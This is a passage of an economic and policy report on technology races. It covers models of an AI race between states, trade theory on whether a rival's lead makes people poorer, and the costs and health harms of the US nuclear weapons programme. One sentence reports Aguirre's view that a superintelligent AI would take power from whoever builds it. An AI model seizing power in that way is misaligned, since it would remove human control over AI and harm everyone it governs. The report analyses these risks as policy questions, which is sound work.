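A race can attract too many research programmes or too few. Suppose an invention is worth 100 to society, and each programme costs 20 and has a 50 percent chance of success. A second programme raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 25, more than the programme costs. A third adds only 12.5, less than it costs. But if the winner collects the full 100, four programmes can each expect to make a profit, so two too many will start. Now suppose the invention is worth 400, but buyers and imitators get most of the value and the winner collects only 50. Only one programme will start, although society would benefit from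 four.

Advocates of racing have a good economic argument. If AI research has large spillovers, private firms will do too little of it, and rivalry with China may persuade the government to pay for more. The argument is weaker if the race makes research secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racers to hide important ideas so that competitors can't copy them. Fewer people would then benefit from each discovery, and more laboratories would repeat work others had already done. Also, when a race speeds up an invention, it adds only the benefit of having that invention sooner.

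### When a state should care about its rank

Some scholars of international relations think governments would accept a loss to stay ahead. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) gives a formula for this, in which a state's satisfaction is its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. The number *k* is larger when the partner is a likely enemy.

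Northland, the invented country from the start of the report, would have $94,000 per household if it raced, against Southland's $85,000, and $105,000 if it traded, against Southland's $110,000. Grieco's formula gives racing a value of 94 + 9*k* and trading a value of 105 − 5*k*, in thousands of dollars. Racing scores higher only if *k* is above about 0.79, which means that Northland would give up 79 cents of its own income for each dollar of lead over Southland. A country that feared invasion might accept that exchange, but it would be a strange one to make in ordinary commerce, where, as the economist Paul Krugman has argued, nations don't compete the way companies do.

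Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about rank prevents cooperation mainly when there are only two states. When there are more, two states that trade with each other both gain relative to those that stay out. If Northland refused to trade with Southland while Southland traded with others, Northland would fall behind all of them. The United States and China are closer to the two-state case in AI than in most fields, though American chip companies still depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

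Powell's model explains why states might care about rank. Each state in the model cares only about its own welfare, but a state that gains more than another can later use its added strength to attack. States can accept unequal gains when war would be too destructive to be worth starting; otherwise, cooperation breaks down. If this is right, nuclear weapons weaken the case for a race between the United States and China, unless AI could make those weapons useless.

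Powell's account seems the most useful for judging what citizens should want. Citizens need rank only for safety, so a government that also values prestige will race in situations where they would prefer to trade.

### Races that everyone can lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Unlike the all-pay contest, which always has a winner, this race can end in disaster for every team, because teams can move faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they do not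 mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *x* raises a team's chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n* with *n* teams, the cut only adds *x* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A larger *μ* makes it safer, because capability then matters more than cutting safety.

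What the teams know about one another matters too. With *μ* at 1.5, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, so the result doesn't imply that governments should keep everything secret. Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for the real AI race, so the percentages are useful only for comparing one situation with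 another.

In that model, a team can lose no more in a disaster than the value of a win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit and examines when it would be in a state's own interest to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant thinking. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses *D*.

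If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

*D* ≥ *W* × *L* × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) / 0.15 − 1.

Here *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. For evenly matched states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6, meaning a catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. By a similar formula, a state should pause even against a racing rival once *D* passes about 8.9. When *D* is between these thresholds, each state wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

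The outcome can differ when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and *D* is 2. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does, which partly supports Anthropic's claim that a lead makes caution easier. But the laggard does best to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The laggard joins the pause only when *D* exceeds about 3.6.

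If catastrophe could mean human extinction, *D* might be far above all these thresholds. In practice, leaders' choices depend on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think leaders are growing more concerned, and cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the government safety institutes that followed. That evidence predates Trump's second term, and Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The model also treats each country as a single actor, although an American president has to think about the next election. Two of the model's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

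Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler table to represent the view of racing's advocates. Each state gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. After counting the risks, they reduce the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, but a state whose rival races still does better by racing too. That would change only if a mutual race were worth less than 0. Their case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that a state can influence whether its rival races, through agreements, threats or simply not racing itself.

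None of these models includes war, one of the three risks that Rendall and colleagues name. Governments can't judge a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that feared falling behind might also bomb its rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, but they think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

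They also cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who believe the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In Armstrong's model, these officials' enmity would be close to 1. Most households' enmity would probably be lower, since life under a rival's influence, however bad, is better than extinction.

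### Would a lead be decisive?

The size of *W* depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay called for a vast building programme to beat China, thinks it could. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of that lead to make AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Other writers worry that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence with no gaps. Either would remove the fear of retaliation that now protects nuclear powers from one another.

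Rapid technological progress could turn even a short lead into a large advantage. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think continued growth in AI will likely bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Five years is a long time in military technology, though it is not obviously enough to disarm a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

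Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive. A country with AI at level 30 might well dominate a rival stuck at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from the history of electricity and similar technologies that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Even with better AI, an army still needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and factories to build them.

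A government that was falling behind would also react. It could steal the leading model: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level would keep out the best-resourced governments. If theft failed, it could sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a leader might pull away quickly if each improvement in algorithms made the next one easier to find.

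A decisive advantage would therefore require the leader's AI to improve very fast, its secrets to stay secret, its factories to keep up, and its rival to hold back from attacking. That combination looks unlikely for a lead of a few months, but not so unlikely that a government can ignore it. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China lets the United States get that far, yet the more firmly Beijing expected an American lead to be decisive, the more reason it would have to attack before the United States could use it.

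Even a decisive victory might not help ordinary people. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for banning AI of this kind, expects AI to take power from whoever builds it, so the AI itself would win. He also says companies hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human labour. Much of that money is now paid to workers, so for a household that lives on wages, the share *s* of such a prize could be negative unless governments taxed the winners and passed the money on.

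### What players do in simulated races

Researchers have also studied AI races through Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among branches of a technology tree, which ends in AI that would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

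Players usually raced. Companies told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns, although many players knew the risks well.

Being first often gave a team no lasting advantage. Several teams tended to reach the most advanced AI in the same turn, and teams stole one another's research in all or nearly all games. In quite a few, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan, which slowed Western companies without stopping them. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, but at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. The games that ended well almost always involved cooperation,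 and some involved a pause before AI reached human level.

The results resemble the models' predictions but only weakly support the models. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves, compared notes and then co-wrote the paper. They built some of the findings into the rules. For example, they designed the game so that companies would outpace governments that failed to act early, then reported that governments were slow. They worked largely from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

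The players were not typical decision-makers either. They were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many worked in AI or were training to. Players from these regions also played China's leaders, so it is hard to learn from the game how Beijing would behave. No player stood to lose a city or an election, so some may have taken more risks than a real government would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge much of this and would like other teams to build and run their own games. A more informative experiment would randomly assign groups to different rules, such as playing with or without inspections, and count how often each group kept its agreements.

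## Trade theory and national accounts: does a rival's lead make people poorer?

Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, argued that a rival's success does not make a country poorer in the way that Pepsi's success tends to hurt Coca-Cola. Yet people who fear coming second in a technological race often fear for their income as well as their safety. They reason that if Chinese companies pull ahead in AI, American companies will sell less and American families will earn less.

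### What a country makes and what it can buy

Krugman was answering politicians such as Bill Clinton, who had compared each nation to a big corporation competing in the global marketplace, and Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, who had blamed Europe's unemployment on a lack of competitiveness with the United States and Japan. Krugman replied that countries, unlike companies, don't go out of business when they can't match their rivals. Coca-Cola's workers buy hardly any Pepsi, but Americans and Europeans buy from and sell to each other, so European success tends to bring Americans better goods and richer customers. Countries also sell mainly to their own people. When Krugman wrote, the United States exported only about 10 percent of its output, while General Motors sold nearly everything it made to people who didn't work there.

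He concluded that a country's living standards depend on how much its own workers produce in an hour, and hardly at all on whether foreign workers produce more.

One important exception is when a rival's progress lowers the price of a country's exports. Suppose a country exports aircraft and imports coffee, and has to cut its aircraft prices by 10 percent because a foreign rival starts selling similar ones. Its workers build as many aircraft as before, but each aircraft now buys a tenth less coffee. Economists say that the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, have worsened. If exports make up 10 percent of its income, its total purchasing power falls by about 1 percent.

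Krugman looked for this effect in the American national accounts. Real gross national product (GNP) per hour measures what Americans produce in an hour of work. Command GNP per hour measures what they can buy with that output, because it adjusts the value of exports for import prices. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer through trade, command GNP would grow more slowly than real GNP.

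From 1959 to 1973, real GNP per hour grew by 1.85 percent a year and command GNP per hour by 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990, when living standards stagnated, those rates fell to 0.73 and 0.65 percent. The gap of 0.08 percentage points a year adds up to about 1.4 percent over those 17 years. Krugman attributed 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power to slower productivity growth at home, and he got similar results for Europe and Japan.

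Newer data strengthen Krugman's case. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Command-basis real gross domestic product* and *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* extend the comparison to 2025. Between 1990 and 2025, while China grew into the main economic rival of the United States, American output rose by about 2.50 percent a year and the purchasing power of that output by about 2.58 percent. These are totals, but dividing both by hours worked would barely change the gap. The equivalent series for GNP, the measure he used, show nearly the same gap up to 2024.

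The same data suggest that technological rivals had little to do with the small loss before 1990. American purchasing power fell by about 1 percent relative to output in 1974 and by slightly more in 1980, both times after a jump in oil prices. Together, those two falls were as large as the entire loss from 1973 to 1990.

Krugman also checked the claim that foreign competition had cut wages by destroying good jobs. The economist Lester Thurow had blamed trade deficits for a 6 percent fall in American real wages, saying they had pushed a million workers into services from manufacturing jobs that paid 30 percent more. But those workers were less than 1 percent of the labour force, so by Thurow's own numbers the average wage fell by less than 0.3 percent. This is a good answer about the average, but each of the million workers would still have lost nearly a quarter of their pay.

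Krugman made an exception for status and power, since a country that grows faster does rise in political rank. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the case for racing on security grounds.

### The case that nations do compete

Comparing GNP with command GNP would show whether a rival had driven down the price of American exports, but not whether it had slowed American productivity, for instance by attracting the laboratories and factories where new ideas come from. If productivity slowed, both measures would grow more slowly, and the gap between them might not change.

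ITIF's *Krugman Flat Wrong that Competitiveness is a Myth* (2011), a combative blog post from a Washington think tank concerned with innovation policy, makes a similar argument. It points out that companies decide where in the world to put research centres and factories by comparing the supply of engineers, taxes, broadband, immigration rules and public funding for research, and that governments compete to offer the best package. On this view, an American firm may face a Chinese or European competitor backed by a national programme.

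Some of ITIF's evidence is weak. It cites trade deficits and the loss of 32 percent of American manufacturing jobs in a decade, but a trade deficit can be a sign of strength. Krugman cites Mexico, which ran large surpluses in the 1980s because it had to pay its foreign debts and could not borrow, then ran deficits after 1990 because investors had regained confidence. ITIF also says that countries compete for industries with high value added, the value a firm adds to the materials it buys. Krugman found that cigarettes and oil refining ranked near the top of American manufacturing in value added per worker, while aerospace and electronics were about average. His figures are decades old, though, and today's chip designers would probably rank much higher.

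The point about laboratories is stronger, because engineers who change jobs or meet at conferences pass on what they know, so some of the spillovers from research stay near where it is done. But the remedies ITIF favours, such as better schools and faster broadband, would mostly help American households even if no other country existed.

### When a rival improves at what you sell

Paul Samuelson, one of the founders of modern trade theory, used a simple example in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) to show that a rival's progress can permanently reduce a country's income, even with free trade and full employment.

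In Samuelson's example, the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000, and there are two goods. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good. He measures a country's real income by multiplying the amounts of the two goods it consumes and taking the square root.

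Without trade, each country uses half its workers to make each good. The United States makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, which gives a real income of 50, or 0.5 per head. China makes 25 units of good 1 and 100 of good 2, which also gives a real income of 50, but only 0.05 per head.

With trade, each country specialises in what it does relatively well. The United States makes 200 units of good 1, China makes 200 of good 2, and they exchange them one for one. Each country now consumes 100 units of each good, so income per head doubles, to 1.0 in the United States and 0.1 in China.

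Now suppose that China gets better at making one of the goods. The effect on American income depends on which one. If Chinese workers become four times as productive in good 2, which China already exports, world output of it rises to 800 units, its price falls and American income doubles again, to 2.0. If instead their output of good 1, America's export, rises from 0.05 to 0.8 units per worker, making a unit of good 2 means giving up 4 units of good 1 in both countries. Neither country can then gain from trade, so the United States goes back to making both goods and its income falls to 0.5.

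| Situation | US income per head | Chinese income per head |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Free trade, China improves in its own export | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Free trade, China improves in America's export | 0.5 | 0.2 |

China ends up equally rich in both cases of progress, but Americans are four times richer in one than in the other, so the example doesn't support the idea that a rival's prosperity is itself the problem. Even in the case where Americans are poorer, American workers are as productive as before and have lost only their gains from trade.

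Samuelson called this version overdramatic and added one with three goods, in which China doubles its productivity in a good that both countries had been making. The United States stops producing that good, and American income falls by 20.6 percent. Samuelson noted that world income still rises, so the winners could in principle compensate the losers, but he thought this was little comfort in a world of separate nations.

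Samuelson didn't conclude that the United States should block imports, and he warned that a democracy defending itself in this way may harm itself. He was more concerned about who loses at home. American workers used to have something like a monopoly on the country's superior capital and know-how, which raised the pay even of janitors and house helpers. As that know-how spread abroad after 1945, lower-middle-class Americans faced much the same pressure on wages as mass immigration would have brought. This is probably the best argument in trade theory that a national lead benefits ordinary citizens. Samuelson described losing that lead as slowing American growth, not as causing an absolute decline.

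### Industries that are hard to win back

In Samuelson's example, a country can move workers between industries at no cost. Ralph Gomory, a mathematician who had run research at IBM, and the economist William Baumol studied what happens when such moves are costly. Their book *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000) deals with industries in which a newcomer has to start on a large scale to match the costs of established producers.

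Suppose a new aircraft maker must spend $30 billion before it can compete, and could then expect to earn $1 billion a year. At 5 percent, interest on the $30 billion would be $1.5 billion a year, so no company enters, even in a country whose engineers are just as good. A country that has the industry therefore tends to keep it, but may not get it back after losing it. Which country makes a product can thus depend on history and luck.

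The world's industries can then be divided among countries in many stable ways, some of which suit one country much better than another. Gomory and Baumol found that a rich country gains when a very poor trading partner acquires its first industries. Past a certain point, though, each additional industry the partner acquires tends to reduce the rich country's income. In AI, this argument applies better to chip manufacturing, which needs enormous factories, than to models, which rivals have so far matched within months.

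Krugman helped to develop the theory of trade with large economies of scale, so he accepted the logic. But in *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate*, Krugman (1996) judged that governments would gain little in practice by acting on it. He also suspected that subtle arguments for supporting particular industries would mostly serve as cover for cruder ones.

### Testing Samuelson's fear

In *Can Productivity Progress in China Hurt the USA?*, Cheng and Zhang (2007) extended Samuelson's example and found that the loss is real but less permanent than he implied. If productivity keeps growing in one country, all the trading countries are likely to benefit in the long run.

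Samuelson's two goods can illustrate why. If Chinese productivity in good 1 keeps rising, from 0.8 to 3.2, China gains the advantage in good 1 and exports it, while the United States switches to good 2, which it used to import. One unit of good 2 now buys 16 units of good 1, and American income per head returns to its original level of 1.0. However, every American worker has had to change industry, and if Chinese productivity grew by 5 percent a year, the recovery would take 28 years, so a worker who was 40 at the start would probably have retired before it ended.

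di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014), in *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, put Samuelson's fear to a quantitative test. They built a model of 75 economies, with estimates of each country's productivity in 19 manufacturing industries, and simulated two futures for China. Average Chinese productivity rose by 14 percent in both. In one, every industry improved at the same rate. In the other, China's weak industries caught up faster, until all of them were equally far behind the world's best. If Samuelson was right to worry, the second future should have been worse for other countries.

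Most of the other 74 countries did much better when China's weak industries caught up than when its growth was even. The average gain across all 74 was 0.42 percent of real consumption in the first case and 0.01 percent in the second. The United States gained 0.178 percent in the first case and 0.014 percent in the second, or about $107 and $8 a year for a household that spends $60,000.

Third countries, which Samuelson's two-country example leaves out, explain this result. Many of them were also productive in China's strongest industries, such as clothing, but few were in its weakest, such as computing machinery and precision instruments. The world therefore gains more from another good producer of machinery or instruments than from another good producer of clothing. Still, countries gained less if China became more like them, and Switzerland, Norway and Nigeria lost slightly.

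Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Samuelson's article, cautions on his blog Conversable Economist that one set of simulations isn't proof. The simulations also don't show what would happen if China took the lead, because in them it narrows the gap but stays well behind the world's best in every industry. The model leaves out the kind of industries Gomory and Baumol studied. And it gives only national averages, which can hide large losses for people whose factories close.

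The harm that Samuelson described has a limit, however. In his model, a rival can take away no more than a country's gains from trade, because the country can always make everything itself. Earlier work that di Giovanni and colleagues cite put the median country's total gain from trade at 4.5 percent. A country growing by 2 percent a year would make up a loss of that size in a little over two years. The limit applies only when firms have time to adjust. If a rival suddenly cut off an essential import, such as advanced chips, the damage in the first year or two could be much greater.

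### Who keeps the value of an invention

A country that leads in a technology also hopes to profit from selling it. How much it profits depends on how the value of an invention is divided between the firm that made it and the people who use it. Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovating firms in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

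Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a lamp from $10 to $8. If the inventor can keep 7 percent of the saving, it charges $8.14 and earns 14 cents on each lamp, while buyers save $1.86. As patents expire and competitors copy the idea, the inventor's profit shrinks, but buyers keep saving.

Nordhaus could not observe innovators' share of the gains from each invention, so he looked at the whole economy outside farming. If innovators kept much of what they created, profit margins should have risen markedly when productivity grew fast. They rose only a little, and from the size of that rise he calculated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gains in the first year. He then assumed that their share shrank by 20 percent a year, that the economy grew by 3 percent a year, and that a dollar of profit lost 10 percent of its value for each year of waiting. On these assumptions, innovators'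 share of all gains over time was 2.2 percent. His other estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on an investment of similar risk, so the 2.2 percent excludes researchers' salaries and the ordinary return on research spending. He took the 20 percent rate from data on patent renewals because his own data couldn't determine it. He also compared American profits with American productivity, although American inventions raise productivity abroad and foreign inventions raise it in the United States. He thought this distorted the estimate but couldn't tell in which direction.

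Even if the true figure were several times higher, users would still get most of the value, and they need not live in the country that made the invention. Suppose an invention is worth $1,000 billion to the world, and the leading country and its rival each have a quarter of the users. If innovators keep 2.2 percent of the value, users in each country gain about $245 billion. The leader also collects $22 billion in profits, which makes its total gain only 9 percent larger than its rival's. This advantage would be larger if the leader got the technology years earlier or refused to sell it, and smaller if foreigners owned some of the shares in the innovating companies.

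### Would AI companies keep more?

The share of the gains that innovators keep varies a great deal between industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's study, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge extra for it, with medicines, where strong patents can let producers keep a large part of the gains. Building a frontier AI model takes so much money and so many advanced chips that only a few companies can do it, and this could protect them from competition as patents protect drug makers.

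On the other hand, information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Nordhaus made this point about the internet companies of the late 1990s. He calculated that the value of their shares should have risen by $5.8 trillion if they could keep 90 percent of the gains from their faster productivity growth, but by only $410 billion if they could keep 7 percent. The actual rise between 1995 and 2000 was close to the higher figure, so investors had apparently expected the companies to keep far more of the gains than innovators usually do.

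AI companies have so far resembled those internet companies more than drugmakers, because rivals soon match their models and customers can easily switch. Chipmakers are better protected because their factories are hard to copy. An AI company might also keep more of the gains by using its best model itself, say to develop drugs, instead of selling access to competitors.

Suppose AI companies could keep 50 percent of the gains in the first year. If their share then shrank as fast as Nordhaus assumed, they would end up with roughly 15 percent of the total value. If it shrank by only 5 percent a year, they would keep about 30 percent.

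If innovators kept 30 percent of the value of a $1,000 billion invention, leadership would be worth far more to a country than if they kept 2.2 percent. The leader would collect $300 billion in profits on top of the $175 billion its users gained, while its rival would get only the $175 billion. But users in the leading country would be $70 billion worse off than if innovators had kept 2.2 percent. A household that owned little stock would pay more for AI and see little of the profit unless taxes redistributed it.

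## The nuclear and space races: who paid and who benefited

The United States came first in the two major technological races of the Cold War. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union, and in July 1969 it landed men on the Moon, which no other country has done. Companies could not sell either achievement to households, as they sell lamps or software. Taxpayers paid nearly the whole cost, and in return they got safety, prestige and some inventions originally meant for other purposes.

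### What nuclear weapons cost

For half a century, nobody in the American government added up what it was spending on nuclear weapons. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) summarised the first attempt, a four-year study published as the book *Atomic Audit*. The study estimated the total at nearly $5.5 trillion from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars, or $5.8 trillion with the future cost of dismantling weapons and cleaning up waste. The explosives were fairly cheap, and about 86 percent of the money went on aircraft, missiles and other means of delivery, on defences, and on targeting and controlling the weapons.

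US spending on nuclear weapons averaged $98 billion a year, or roughly $490 for every American. This was about 29 percent of all military spending in the period, according to *Nuclear Reckoning* in Issues in Science and Technology. The government spent more only on Social Security and non-nuclear defence.

Schwartz's total is probably too low, although his past lobbying for Greenpeace might suggest a bias toward a high figure. The largest uncertainty is how much of the cost of ordinary forces to count, since many army and navy units also carried nuclear weapons. He counted 15 percent, or $1.2 trillion, but suspected the true share was much higher in the 1950s and 1960s.

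The net cost of the race is harder to know, because a country without nuclear weapons might have paid for more soldiers and tanks. President Eisenhower expected nuclear weapons to save money this way. Schwartz doubts that they did, because the army found in wargames that fighting a nuclear-armed enemy would take more troops and medical staff.

### Miners, soldiers, downwinders and islanders

The nuclear race also harmed the health of a small minority. Uranium miners breathed radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Many were Navajo, and according to Native News Online, nearly 30 million tons of uranium were mined on Navajo land between 1944 and 1986. Government doctors began studying miners in 1950, but an advisory committee set up by President Clinton concluded in 1995 that the government had failed to require proper ventilation or to warn the miners adequately.

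Soldiers, sailors and civilian workers took part in the nuclear tests. Some tracked radioactive clouds or cleaned contaminated ships and aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). The government exploded 100 bombs at or above ground level in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and the wind carried fallout to people who had no part in the programme.

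Most organs of these "downwinders" received more radiation from fallout on the ground than from anything they ate or breathed in. The thyroid was the exception, because most of its dose came from contaminated food, especially milk. Radioactive iodine fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and the iodine collected in the thyroids of children who drank the milk. American Scientist (2006) estimates that the thyroid of a girl born in St George, Utah, in 1951 would have received about 0.3 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) if she drank shop-bought cow's milk, 2 gray if she drank goat's milk and 0.04 gray if she drank no milk. A whole-body CT scan gives about 0.02 gray. Officials assured the public at the time that all the dangerous material stayed inside the test site.

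The highest radiation doses were in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed on behalf of the United Nations. On 1 March 1954 the Bravo test was more powerful than its designers expected, and the wind blew ash onto inhabited atolls. The 82 people on two of them received an average thyroid dose of 88 gray. These islanders suffered some of the worst harm from the American programme, and they could not vote in American elections.

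Soviet villagers fared badly too. Children living 110 kilometres from the first Soviet test, in Kazakhstan, received an average thyroid dose of 2.2 gray.

### How many people fell ill

Doctors can't tell whether fallout caused a particular cancer, because such tumours look like any others, so researchers estimate the total number of cancers it caused. In American Scientist, Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the National Cancer Institute used records from monitoring stations and rain gauges to work out how much radioactive iodine fell in each county. They estimated the dose to people of different ages and diets, then applied the cancer risk seen in people whose doses are better known, such as X-ray patients and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

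They concluded that the Nevada tests might eventually cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers in the United States, on top of some 400,000 that would have occurred anyway. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. Fewer than one in ten thyroid cancers is fatal. Radiation from fallout on the ground, including fallout from foreign tests, might cause another 22,000 cancers, half of them fatal. In the Marshall Islands, they expected fallout to cause 219 thyroid cancers, in addition to the 126 that would normally occur.

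Very small individual risks can produce totals like these. If fallout adds one chance in 10,000 to each person's risk of cancer, a population of 160 million will have 16,000 extra cases. But risks that small are hard to measure directly. CDC's *Potential Health Consequences from Exposure of the United States Population* explains that ordinary variation in cancer rates can hide the effect of a low dose. It also reports that the survivors' risk of solid cancers rose in proportion to dose, with no sign of a safe threshold.

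Meyers (2019), in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, used death records instead. Far from Nevada, fallout landed mainly where it happened to rain as the cloud passed over, so some counties received much more than others for reasons unrelated to their residents' health. Meyers compared changes in each county's death rate with the fallout it had received, and estimated that the tests caused between 145,300 and 429,400 deaths from 1952 to 1988.

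Adjusting for age differences between counties lowers the upper figure to about 157,000. Only 28,600 to 69,800 of the deaths were from cancer, and the evidence that low doses of radiation cause other fatal diseases is much weaker. The evidence therefore seems to support an estimate of tens of thousands of cancers well, but not one of hundreds of thousands of deaths.

### Compensation

Congress created a compensation programme in 1990, decades after most of the exposure, and let it expire in 2024. In July 2025 it revived the programme and widened it to cover downwinders throughout Idaho, New Mexico and Utah, uranium workers employed as late as 1990, and people who had lived near waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. The deadline for claims is 31 December 2027. The Congressional Research Service gives these totals for the old and new rules together, as of 24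 August 2026:

| Group | Usual payment now | Claims approved | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | $100,000 | 31,175 | $1,753 million |
| Uranium workers | $100,000 | 9,812 | $980 million |
| Participants in tests | $100,000 | 5,837 | $429 million |
| People near Manhattan Project waste | $50,000 or more; $25,000 to survivors | 5,170 | $235 million |

The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Surpasses $1B In Awards Under Reauthorized Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2026) reports that awards under the renewed law had passed $1 billion by November. The department's *AWARDS TO DATE 04/16/2026* (2026) lists $2.74 billion in awards for earlier claims, which brings the total above $3.7 billion, less than 0.1 percent of what the weapons cost. The payments don't rise with inflation, and the $100,000 that Congress set for miners in 1990 now buys less than half as much as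 it did then.

Claimants have to show that they lived or worked in a listed place and developed a listed disease. They do not have to show that radiation caused the disease, which would be impossible, so payment depends on which places and diseases the programme lists. Four of the five counties most affected by Nevada fallout are in Idaho, which the law left out until 2025, according to East Idaho News' *The government is paying Idahoans who got sick after nuclear bomb tests* (2026).

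The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2017) gave two objections to expanding the programme: a scientific review ordered by Congress did not support extending the downwind area, and uranium mining after 1971 was largely commercial. KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026) reports that supporters of a new bill want more illnesses covered and payments of $150,000. One campaigner pointed to a friend with prostate cancer, which doesn't qualify, though the CDC considers the evidence linking that disease to radiation weak.

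The Marshall Islands received a separate $150 million fund under an agreement that took effect in 1986. A tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion in damages, most of which the islanders have never received.

### Did the weapons keep the peace?

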